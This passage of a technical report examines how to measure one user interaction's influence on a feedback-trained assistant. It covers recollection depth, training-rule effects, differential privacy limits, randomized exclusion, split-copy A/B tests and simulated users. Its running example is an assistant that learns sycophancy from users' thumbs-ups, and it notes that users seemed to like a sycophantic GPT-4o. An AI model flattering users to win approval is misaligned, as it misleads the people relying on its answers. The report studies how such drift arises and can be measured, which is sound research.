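Rege also lists RFT-Inf, a method that covers a longer stretch of training. It retraces the path of the parameters to estimate how a sample affects the final training reward. A sample can be an item in the data set or one of the times the model trains on that item. Rege treats this as a related question about long-term influence, but with a different unit and a different f from his own.

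## Which weaker questions about influence still have definite answers?

To know Ana's full recollection influence in a real product, a company would have to know how every later user would have reacted to a slightly different assistant. It can instead ask a weaker question by letting later data respond to the change for only a limited time, considering many interactions together, or looking for an upper limit on an influence rather than its size.

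### Letting the later data respond for a limited time

Rege describes a family of counterfactuals between replay and recollection. The altered learner collects its own data for L rounds after the interaction in question, where L is the recollection depth. After those rounds, new interactions have the probabilities that the unaltered learner would give them. A depth of zero is averaged replay, and a depth that covers all later rounds is full recollection.

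We can picture this with two copies of the assistant. Both learn from every conversation after Ana's, but only the normal copy has learned from Ana. The altered copy answers the next L users. Then the normal copy answers the remaining users, while the altered copy keeps learning from those conversations. At the end we measure p in the altered copy and compare its average value with the average in a normal assistant that answered everyone itself.

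When the normal copy takes over, only the rule for choosing answers returns to normal, and the later data still differ from the original log. If the altered copy gave the third user a blunt answer and he liked it, both copies learned from that, so the normal copy is blunter with everyone who follows.

Rege proves that the depth determines how much of the future-law correction we count. With n later rounds,

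influence at depth L = averaged replay + C₁ + C₂ + … + C_L

full recollection influence − influence at depth L = C_(L+1) + … + C_n

Here C_s is the average contribution of the s-th later round. For each interaction that could happen in that round, we multiply the rate at which its probability changes as Ana's learning weight rises by the amount the interaction would add to the expected final f. C_s is the sum of these products.

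Take the version of the example with steps of 0.02 and let 29 people use the assistant after Ana. A difference of 0.02 in p changes the next expected step by 0.02 × 0.024 = 0.00048. That change then grows by the factor of 1.024 in every remaining round, so C_s = 0.00048 × 1.024^(29−s). Adding up the contributions gives

influence at depth L = 0.02 × (1 + 1.024^29 − 1.024^(29−L))

| Depth L | Ana's influence | Share of the full effect |
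|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.028 | 71% |
| 20 | 0.035 | 88% |
| 29 | 0.040 | 100% |

Half of Ana's effect comes from feedback, which builds up over all 29 later rounds. The first of these adds about 0.0009 and the last about 0.0005. Early rounds add more because their effects have longer to grow, but a five-round window still leaves out the other 24.

Rege also gives a limit on what a short window misses:

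|full influence − influence at depth L| ≤ B · Σ S_s · O_s · (ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_(s−1)), summed over s from L + 1 to n

B bounds the size of the original change, and ρ_u bounds how much the update in a later round u can magnify a difference on a fixed log. Together they bound how far the change can propagate. S_s and O_s bound the sensitivity and the spread in round s. The resulting bound is the earlier one on the whole gap between replay and recollection, but summed over only the omitted rounds. Someone who can tolerate a certain error can therefore choose the smallest L that brings the bound below that error.

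Suppose we accept an error of 0.005. In Ana's growing loop, the limit gives a required depth of 24, although 20 is enough. If the company pulls p towards 0.5 strongly enough for her effect to halve every 19 rounds, the limit gives a required depth of four, and even replay is within 0.004 of the full influence.

A short window misses less influence in absolute terms in the fading loop because the full effect is smaller. But a window with a depth of five misses about 40% of the full effect in both loops, because replay influence fades too. A short window is therefore enough to show that an old interaction no longer matters much, but not to estimate the ratio between two small influences.

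To find the influence at depth L, a company has to know its update rule and how users would react to the altered assistant for L rounds. If action-only dependence and overlap hold, it can reweight its logs as before, but each weight contains the answer probabilities of only L rounds. This makes the estimate steadier but leaves out the later feedback. In the earlier reweighting example, cutting the weights from 50 rounds to ten would reduce the number of logs needed from about 6,000 to about six. Rege's limit on the error still requires knowledge of the users, because S_s and O_s depend on how people would behave in the omitted rounds.

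Recollection depth is most useful for debugging an update. An engineer can compare the influence at depths of zero, five and ten. If it stays at 0.020, the problem is entirely in how the assistant learned from Ana. If it grows, people's reactions to the changed assistant are adding to the influence, and a smaller step for Ana's update alone would not remove that cause.

Rege suggests that the scores of Hu and colleagues, and those of Shu and colleagues, are proxies for such targets, with a small L and an f measured soon after the update. Both methods stop before the altered model has collected any data, so in practice their depth is zero. Stopping early also differs from limiting the depth. Ana's full effect is 0.0225 after five later users, but her effect at depth five is 0.0245 when measured after all 29, because the changes to those five conversations go on affecting later ones.

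### Asking about a group of interactions or a training rule

A company usually decides whether to use thumbs-ups at all, whether to exclude certain accounts, or which conversations to filter out, rather than whether to learn from Ana in particular. Suppose users approve of flattery twice as often as bluntness, so the company considers learning from only a random half of the thumbs-ups on flattering answers. The assistant starts at p = 0.5, takes steps of 0.02 and serves 30 people. Without the filter, the expected p rises to 0.673. With it, the remaining approvals of flattery and bluntness balance, and the expected p stays at 0.5. Learning from all the thumbs-ups therefore raises the expected p by 0.173 compared with filtering them.

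This comparison holds fixed the starting model, the population of users and the date the rule takes effect. Everything after that date can change. The rule is a better-defined intervention than the removal of a later interaction because it means the same thing in every possible future. We had trouble saying what counts as Ben's interaction in a future where he gets a different answer. The rule doesn't require us to identify a matching interaction because it filters whatever thumbs-ups arrive, much like the modified treatment policies of Díaz and colleagues.

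A rule also helps when one person has several conversations. Suppose Ana returns after Ben, and she approves of flattery and bluntness as often as he does. The expected final p is 0.529 if the assistant learns from everyone and 0.504 if it never learns from Ana's account. The rule covers whichever second conversation she has, so we do not have to decide which one to hold fixed.

We can also measure a group's total effect without choosing a convention for dividing the credit. In the original example with steps of 0.2, learning from Ana's recorded interaction and then from Ben raises the expected p from 0.5 to 0.788, so the group effect is 0.288.

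A definite answer still requires details such as whether the company announces the filter. If it does, users may press thumbs-up less often because they think it no longer counts, so a public filter could have a different effect from a secret one.

The effect of changing a rule is also much easier to detect than that of a single update. Suppose the company gives separate groups of users their own copies of the assistant and wants an effect to be three times its standard error. After 29 more users, Ana's update has changed the final p by 0.040, but the final p varies between groups with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The company would therefore need about 150 groups with her update and 150 without. For the filter, it would need about seven groups with it and seven without.

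The difference widens as the product grows. If the steps are ten times smaller and there are 300 users instead of 30, the filter's effect is still about 0.175, but Ana's falls to 0.004. Detecting her effect then takes roughly ten times as many groups, each ten times larger.

Logs are less helpful here than experiments. A filter changes the assistant more than skipping a single update does, so the real logs resemble the altered ones less and the weights vary more. The company also can't get the filter's effect by adding up scores for single interactions. For the thumbs-ups that the filter would discard, the replay influences add up to 0.138 on average and the recollection influences to 0.195, while the true effect is 0.173. The replay sum is too low because it leaves out the feedback. Recollection scores each interaction as if the assistant still learned from all the others, so its sum includes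 feedback that the filter would have weakened.

For the same reason, we cannot infer what any one member did from a group effect. If a group contains one approved flattering answer and one approved blunt answer, learning from both may change almost nothing, even though each had a clear effect. A group can also have a large effect when no member does. Starting at 0.5, the assistant is almost certain to end in constant flattery with or without Ana's update, but with the filter the chance is 50%. The rule therefore explains the assistant's disposition to flatter, which Ana's thumbs-up hardly affects. The filter removes the bias but does not produce a balanced assistant, because in the other half of cases the assistant ends in constant bluntness.

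People may object that this changes the subject. Someone who has received a harmful answer often wants to know what caused *that* answer, and the fact that the company trains on thumbs-ups may seem too general to help.

An engineer can partly answer this objection by testing progressively narrower rules, such as a filter on thumbs-ups about medical questions. Eventually the groups become too small to distinguish their effects from noise, usually well before they shrink to one person. A claim about a single interaction therefore depends on replay or on assumptions about how chance events carry over to the counterfactual.

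The reply is stronger when the question is whom to hold responsible. If Ben complains about flattery, his complaint is presumably against the company, which chose the rule, and not against Ana. His question is then close to whether a different rule would have made the answer he got less likely. Knowing that still wouldn't tell him whether he would have got a blunt answer on that occasion.

### Setting an upper limit on influence

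It is sometimes enough to know that no single record could have mattered much. Differential privacy is a property of training methods that guarantees this, usually because developers add random noise. Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, give the standard definition. Take any two sets of data that differ in one record, and any event that depends on the output. In the strict version, called pure differential privacy,

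P(event with one data set) ≤ e^ε × P(event with the other)

This must hold in both directions. The number ε is the privacy loss, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The approximate version adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.

With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one record can raise the probability of an event from 0.5 to at most 0.553. Applying the same rule to the probability that the event doesn't happen lowers this limit to 0.548. For a property that lies between 0 and 1, such as p, one record can change the average by at most about 0.05.

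*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) shows that this guarantee limits the causal effect of changing one data point while leaving the other causes alone. It therefore limits influence, provided that "removing" Ana's record means replacing it with another, such as one without a thumbs-up. The guarantee covers every possible replacement, so it also limits the effects of rewriting her record or substituting a typical user's.

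### Including the reactions of later users

The original guarantees for data that arrive over time assumed a fixed stream of records, which a feedback loop does not have. Jain and colleagues therefore defined a stricter, adaptive version as a game in which an adversary chooses every record after seeing all earlier outputs. Once during the game, the adversary submits two versions of a record, and a hidden switch determines which one the training method receives. The method passes if everything the adversary sees has nearly the same probabilities under both settings of the switch.

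In Ana's case, the two versions are her record with and without the thumbs-up, and the adversary takes the place of Ben and everyone after him. The adversary may react to the outputs in any way, so the limit holds however people react. This is a big advantage over reweighting, which fails if users read a published flattery score for the current version. If the guarantee covers every version of the model, it also covers a score calculated from the model, and the company doesn't need to know how people respond to that score.

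*Improved Differential Privacy for SGD via Optimal Private Linear Operators* (Denisov, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a pure differential privacy guarantee for fixed streams also holds for adaptive streams, with the same ε. For any particular sequence of outputs, the adversary's responses give two fixed streams that differ in one record, and the guarantee for fixed streams limits how much the probability of that sequence can differ between them. Because this limit holds for every sequence, it also holds for every event.

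Approximate differential privacy can fail when later records depend on earlier outputs. *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (Bun, Gaboardi and Wagaman, 2026) simplifies an example from Denisov and colleagues. A program first publishes a random code. It then outputs zero every time, unless an incoming record equals the code, in which case it reveals all its data. With a code of 30 binary digits and 1,000 records fixed in advance, the chance of a match is at most about one in a million, which a small δ allows for. But a user who sees the code can send it back and make the program reveal its data.

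A company therefore cannot assume that a guarantee for a fixed data set holds for a deployed assistant. It needs pure differential privacy or a proof for adaptive inputs. Denisov and colleagues give such a proof for a broad class of methods that add Gaussian noise to running totals. These methods matter for machine learning because the parameters after many simple training steps are a running total of the gradients. Even training on a fixed archive needs the adaptive guarantee, since each gradient depends on the parameters from earlier steps.

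### What the limit costs and leaves out

A simple way to protect Ana is to choose each step partly at random. Each interaction calls for a step up, a step down or no step. Suppose the assistant takes the correct option with probability 0.356 and each of the other two with probability 0.322. The ratio of these probabilities is e^0.1, so the method has a privacy loss of 0.1 per interaction. With steps of 0.2, Ana's recollection influence falls from 0.248 to about 0.007, well below the ceiling of 0.05. But the assistant hardly learns from anybody, and p moves up or down at random after about two interactions in three.

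Better methods need less noise. The binary tree mechanism groups records into blocks of one, two, four, eight and so on, and adds noise to each block's total. With 1,024 records, each record is in only 11 blocks, and any running total combines at most ten blocks, so the noise builds up slowly. Denisov and colleagues calculated the best noise of a certain kind for training. On a standard language-modeling benchmark, this closed two-thirds of the performance gap between ordinary training and the best earlier single-pass private method.

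For some tasks, publishing repeatedly still adds a lot of error. Jain and colleagues consider a health agency that keeps publishing the number of cases of the most common condition. If the agency tracks enough conditions, the worst-case error under approximate differential privacy is at least T^(1/3) times the error for a single publication, ignoring logarithms, where T is the number of records. For a million records, that factor is about 100.

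Adaptive inputs can also make private methods less accurate. Bun and colleagues construct a task in which a private method stays accurate for an enormous number of rounds on fixed streams, while every method that meets a certain adaptive guarantee becomes inaccurate after a constant number of rounds. Their method for fixed streams satisfies the pure definition, so it stays private when the inputs adapt, but it loses its accuracy. The task is artificial, and they leave open whether a more natural one would show the same gap.

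The guarantee also covers only effects that pass through the protected record. Tschantz and colleagues describe Ada and her son Byron, who both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing Ada's answer. But changing her genes could also change Byron's answer, because he might have inherited them, so the total effect could be twice as large. Likewise, if Ana recommends the assistant to Ben and this changes how he rates it, erasing her whole visit changes both their records.

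Privacy losses add up across records. With ε = 0.1 per record, the ceiling for an event with probability 0.5 is 0.548 for one record, 0.591 for two and 0.816 for ten. A user with ten conversations therefore needs a guarantee that covers her whole account, called user-level privacy, which requires more noise. For 30 records the ceiling is 0.975, so differential privacy does little to stop an assistant from learning a preference that most of its users share, and it can rule out Ana as the cause of sycophancy without making sycophancy unlikely.

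A ceiling does not give the direction of an influence either. With ε = 0.1, Ana's record may have made the assistant slightly more flattering, slightly less so, or neither. The ceiling also does not determine what would have happened on one occasion. Suppose her record raised Ben's chance of a flattering answer from 0.475 to 0.525, the largest increase the guarantee allows, and he got one. The probability that he would have got a blunt answer without her record could be anywhere from about 10% to 100%, depending on how the random draws with her record relate to those without it.

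### Choosing the question by its purpose

| Purpose | Suitable question | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging one update | Replay, then influence at increasing depths | The log and update rule; for greater depths, users' reactions over L rounds |
| Explaining a lasting disposition | Effect of a training rule or a large group of interactions | An experiment or a reliable model of users |
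| Dividing responsibility for what happened | Replay shares | The log and update rule |
| Assuring one person that her data mattered little | Upper limit on influence | A proof about the training method |
| Deciding what to train on | Effect of the rule under consideration, with new data | An experiment or a reliable model of users |

The company has to prepare for some of these questions before anyone asks them. It can run replay years later if it has kept the log, the starting model and the random numbers used in training. It also needs the probability of every answer at the time the assistant gave it to reweight the log for greater depths. Differential privacy requires the most preparation, because the noise has to be part of training from the start. If the company trained without noise and Ana asks next year how much her conversation mattered, it cannot add the guarantee to the model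 it already has.

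## What can be learned by running experiments on a deployed system?

A company can restore an old version of its assistant from a backup, but it cannot return its users to their earlier state. To find out what Ben would have done if the assistant had not learned from Ana, it could load the version at p = 0.5 and ask him to repeat his question. But Ben has already read one answer, which may affect what he thinks of another, so his second conversation would not be a rerun of the first.

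An experiment therefore has to start before the interactions it studies. If the company randomly chooses which interactions the assistant learns from, or which users get which version, the groups differ only by chance and by what the company changed. The difference between the groups' average results then estimates an average effect, but not Ana's effect on Ben in particular.

### Leaving out interactions at random

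In the simplest design, one assistant serves everybody. The software logs each interaction and then, with a fixed probability such as 10%, excludes it from training by setting its learning weight to zero. The company compares what happens soon after excluded interactions with what happens soon after the others. Users cannot notice the exclusion directly because it happens after the assistant has answered and they have reacted.

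Since the draw doesn't depend on what the interaction contains, the comparison estimates a slot-level influence. In the example with steps of 0.2, the company could exclude half of all interactions and record whether the next user presses thumbs-up. If an interaction that starts from p = 0.5 is excluded, p stays at 0.5 and 60% of next users press it. If the assistant learns from the interaction, p averages 0.54 and 61.6% do. To detect this difference reliably, the company would need nearly 15,000 interactions in each group, all starting from p = 0.5.

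Sorting the interactions into types can reveal more. The comparison remains fair within each type because the draw does not depend on the content. Among flattering answers that earned a thumbs-up, the next user approves 68% of the time if the assistant learned from the interaction and 60% if it did not, so fewer than 600 interactions in each group are enough to detect the difference. In the example, all approved flattering answers are alike, so this 8-point difference is also Ana's own average effect on the next user. In a real product, the result would be an average over the many different conversations within each type.

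Health researchers use a similar design to test phone apps that send people messages throughout the day. Shi, Wu and Dempsey (2021), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in the Presence of Cluster-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, describe micro-randomized trials, in which whether the app intervenes may be randomized at hundreds or thousands of moments. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, formally defined how the effect of one such treatment varies with the person's situation and past responses. They applied the definition to an app for reducing heavy drinking and smoking among students. *A Meta-Learning Method for Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects* (2023) explains that these effects depend on the moment and on the characteristics the researcher chooses, and average over everything else. Sorting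 interactions by answer and reaction is one such choice.

Researchers call these quantities causal excursion effects. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) interprets them as comparisons between brief departures (excursions) from the trial's random treatment plan. If the effect covers a longer period, its definition must include a rule for treatment during the rest of that period.

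The same applies to an assistant, because the company keeps excluding interactions at random after the one it is studying, and learning from fewer people weakens the feedback. With steps of 0.02, Ana's effect after 29 later users falls from the usual 0.040 to 0.037 if the assistant doesn't learn from a tenth of those users, and to 0.028 if it doesn't learn from half. Excluding half gives the most precise comparison for a given number of interactions, but the feedback loop being measured then differs more from the one in the ordinary product.

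Health trials also differ from this experiment in who receives the treatment. Shi and colleagues note that existing methods assume participants are independent and that treating one does not affect another. These assumptions fail if the app learns from everybody, since one person's response can change the messages others receive. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (2022), by Zhang, Janson and Murphy, develops statistical methods for such data. The methods require, among other conditions, a minimum probability for each treatment and treatment probabilities that change smoothly with what the algorithm has learned.

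Dependence between users complicates measuring how a treatment affects people. For attribution, that dependence is the effect we want to measure. The assistant itself receives the treatment, and there is only one assistant, so the company has to compare many moments in the assistant's history.

This design works for effects that appear quickly, if the assistant keeps returning to similar states. It fails if p reaches 1 and stays there, because later exclusions no longer change anything. It also cannot measure effects on the final model, because the included and excluded interactions all lead to the same final p. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) addresses long-term effects in micro-randomized trials, but a trial with many participants has many final outcomes to compare, while this experiment has only one.

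### Splitting the model into copies

To get more than one final model, the company can split its users among copies of the assistant:

1. It makes identical copies of the current version.
2. It assigns each user to a copy at random and keeps them there.
3. In half of the copies, it changes one thing, such as skipping an update or filtering thumbs-ups.
4. Each copy serves its own users and learns only from them.
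5. After a set number of rounds, the company compares the average f of the changed copies with that of the others.

This design measures recollection as long as users of different copies do not influence one another. That condition fails if, for example, Ana recommends the assistant to Ben and he uses a different copy.

Companies already run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a product. But they often train both versions on everyone's data, which removes the fourth step. Suppose two copies of Ana's assistant differ only in whether they learned from her, and both then learn from all later users. If each update is 0.02, the copies start 0.02 apart. Their later updates are identical, so they stay 0.02 apart, as under replay, and the test doesn't measure any of the future-law correction.

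Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They simulated 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items while two recommendation algorithms shared a pool of data. In the worst cases, the ordinary A/B test exaggerated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten, often because one algorithm learned from items that only its competitor had tried.

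Brennan and colleagues also looked for the bias in a real test that assigned whole countries to different algorithms. The new algorithm recommended more recently published content. In countries that kept the old algorithm, people also watched more of this content if their tastes overlapped with those of people in countries that got the new one. This suggests that data leaked from one group to the other, although they acknowledge that the before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

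One remedy is a data-diverted experiment, in which each algorithm trains only on data from its own users. Another is to assign clusters of similar users together, so that most of the data relevant to a user comes from people with the same algorithm. A simple case of a theoretical model shows how the remedies compare. Suppose the data generated when everyone uses the new algorithm would raise engagement by 4 points, and the data generated when everyone uses the old one would raise it by 2, whichever algorithm learns from the data. An ordinary test misses the whole 2-point advantage, because both algorithms learn from the same mixture. Data diversion gives each algorithm half as much data, which halves the advantage, so the test misses 1 point. If a user's own cluster supplies 80% of the relevant data, the clustered test misses 0.4 points.

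A third design also divides the items, so each group of users sees only its own half of the catalog. In one set of Brennan and colleagues' simulations, this design reduced the bias most, but it makes the test less like the real product.

Having less data also reduces Ana's influence. If 30 people use the assistant in a day, her effect grows to 0.041 by the evening. If the company splits them between two copies, each copy serves 15 people and her effect reaches only 0.029. For a fair comparison, the company has to wait until each copy has served as many people as the undivided product would have.

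*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes a way to use everyone's data without mixing the two versions. An extra model estimates how likely each logged recommendation was to come from each group. Each version then trains on all the data but gives more weight to recommendations typical of its own group.

Suppose one copy of the assistant flatters 70% of the time, another 50%, and they have equal numbers of users. Flattering answers then make up 60% of the pooled data. Weighting flattering answers by 0.7/0.6, or 1.17, and blunt answers by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, restores the first copy's proportions of 70% and 30%. The method requires that users react to an answer the same way whichever copy gave it, unless the extra model also accounts for their reactions. Brennan and colleagues object that the probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice, though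 this would be easier for a company that stores its assistant's answer probabilities.

Si compared four methods in a simulated video site with about 1.28 million users, repeating each test 100 times. The two versions differed in how much they favored videos that people were likely to finish. The table shows the results for the effect on the share of short videos. Its last column comes from separate tests in which both versions were identical, so a sound method should report a difference only 5% of the time.

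| Training during the test | Average error | Spread between repeated tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions use all data | 0.018 | 0.002 | 4% |
| Neither version retrains | 0.011 | 0.001 | 6% |
| Each version uses its own data | −0.003 | 0.015 | 94% |
| Weighted training | 0.002 | 0.004 | 45% |

Training each group's model on separate data nearly eliminated the average error, but almost every test then found a difference that did not exist. The usual formula gave a standard error of about 0.001 because it treats users as independent. But everyone in a group shares one model, so chance events in its training affect them all, and the real spread of the estimates was about 15 times as large. Adding users to the two groups would not solve this if their models still happened to develop differently. The company needs more copies of the model, and it has to count copies instead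 of users when it calculates the uncertainty.

### How many copies an experiment needs

Researchers often plan an experiment so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The true effect then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the chance of detection.) Let the noise be the standard deviation of f among copies that the company treats alike. With n copies in each arm, the standard error is the noise times √(2/n), so

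n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (noise / effect)² ≈ 15.7 × (noise / effect)²

If the noise is 100 times the effect of one interaction, each arm needs about 157,000 copies. If a copy needs 10,000 users to learn normally, the experiment needs more than three billion people.

Now suppose the company skips a block of 100 interactions in each changed copy. If their effects add up and the noise stays the same, the total effect is as large as the noise, and about 16 copies in each arm are enough. The number of copies needed falls by a factor of 10,000 because it is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

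The effects add up fully only if they point in the same direction, as they would for 100 approved flattering answers. At p = 0.5, learning from a typical interaction raises p a fifth as much as learning from Ana's, because some users approve of blunt answers and others approve of nothing. A block of 100 typical interactions would have the same effect as 20 like Ana's, so each arm would need about 390 copies.

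The copies can run one after another instead of all at once. A company could reset one assistant to its starting state every week and count each week as a new copy. But users who remember last week's version might behave differently, and the world changes from week to week. Brennan and colleagues note the same carryover problem in designs that alternate between two versions.

### The effect of a single vote

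Researchers have measured the later effects of one small event in a setting with many separate histories. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied comments on a news site where users voted on each other's contributions. They randomly gave some comments an artificial positive or negative vote at the start and used the others as a comparison. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News.

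In a randomized experiment, an artificial positive vote on a comment made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate it favorably and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Negative votes had no lasting effect because other users tended to correct them. Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, explains that the votes had to be assigned at random because a comment with many early votes may simply be good. He and his co-authors found little evidence that the artificial votes attracted different kinds of voters, and concluded that at least part of the effect came from changed opinions.

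The size and direction of such effects vary between sites. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar experiment on Reddit, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. An artificial up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but did not clearly raise those of comments. A down-vote lowered comment scores by 37%, whereas the earlier experiment had found that users corrected negative votes. Reddit ranks contributions by score, so a vote can change how many people see a contribution as well as what they think of it. A few contributions get enormous scores, which makes the averages noisy even with tens of thousands of cases.

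These experiments worked because each comment had its own score, and a vote on one comment mostly affected later votes on that comment. The researchers could therefore average over thousands of nearly separate histories, much like the parallel worlds of the music-market experiment.

A shared model mixes such histories. If the assistant learns from Ana and skips the next user, every later user gets an assistant affected by both decisions. A company could keep the histories separate by giving each conversation its own copy of the model, but then Ana's interaction couldn't influence Ben through the model, which is the effect the company wants to measure.

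### The cost of serving different models

Splitting a product makes it worse for some users. In Si's simulation, training each version on its own data lowered the value of the recommendations by about 0.1% compared with giving everyone the same version. When only 20% of users got the new version, their recommendations were about 0.5% less valuable, because that version had less data to learn from. Si points out that large platforms run thousands of experiments a day, so small losses add up. For a language model, the company also has to pay to train and run every copy.

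The ethical problems depend on what the company changes. Skipping a few updates at random probably harms nobody. But testing whether approval makes an assistant more flattering may require letting some copies become very flattering, and their users may act on bad advice. Those users cannot judge the risk if they do not know they have a different model. Telling them would be fairer, but it could change how they rate the answers and therefore the result.

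The company can reduce the harm by setting limits in advance, for example by withdrawing any copy whose p exceeds 0.8. Such a rule changes what the experiment measures, which becomes the effect of an update in a loop that stops at 0.8. The company also has to monitor more than approval, because users may like a sycophantic model, as they seemed to in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o.

Leaving out interactions at random avoids most of these costs. Everyone uses the same assistant, and the company loses only some training data.

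### Simulated users

A company can also avoid experimenting on people by using language models to simulate users. It can restart the simulation from the same state as often as it likes, with and without Ana's update. The results apply to real users only if the simulated ones react to a changed assistant as real people would.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of similarity to human behavior and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators tended to be too cooperative, give too much information at once and complain too little. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages as a user, compared with 15% for people. The customer-service assistant succeeded in 63.6% of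 conversations with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators. The people were also playing assigned roles, so they too may differ from real customers.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that general ability did not reliably make a model a better simulator, and cite a 2025 study by Naous and colleagues with a similar result.

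Simulated ratings are a particular concern for an assistant that learns from approval. Zhou and colleagues found that simulators rated the quality of conversations more favorably than people did. Suppose simulated users approved of flattering answers at a rate of 0.9 and blunt answers at a rate of 0.5, both 10 percentage points too high. In the original example, the future-law correction would then be 0.056 instead of 0.048. This error does not cancel when we compare the two versions, and running more simulations would make the estimate more precise without removing the error.

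Training a user simulator on real conversations can lead to a better assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with a model that was only told to act as a user won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no clear improvement. An assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%.

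Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that four models specialized in imitating users or human behavior did worse than most general models. They attribute this to the specialized models' trouble following complicated instructions. The two results are compatible because Suh and colleagues trained and tested their simulator on open-ended conversations, while Zhou and colleagues gave theirs detailed customer-service roles. A simulator that is useful for one product may therefore be unreliable for another.

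Suh and colleagues trained their main simulator on real conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. If a changed assistant gives answers unlike any in those conversations, the simulator's predictions of how people would react are extrapolations. Reweighting existing logs has the same limitation.

A company could check its simulator by running a real experiment on a change large enough to measure, such as the filter on thumbs-ups. If the simulator predicted the filter's effect correctly, the company would have more reason to trust it about smaller changes. But the simulator could get the total right because its errors cancel out. For example, it could overestimate how much users approve of flattery early on and underestimate it later. Those errors would matter when predicting the effect of a single update like Ana's.
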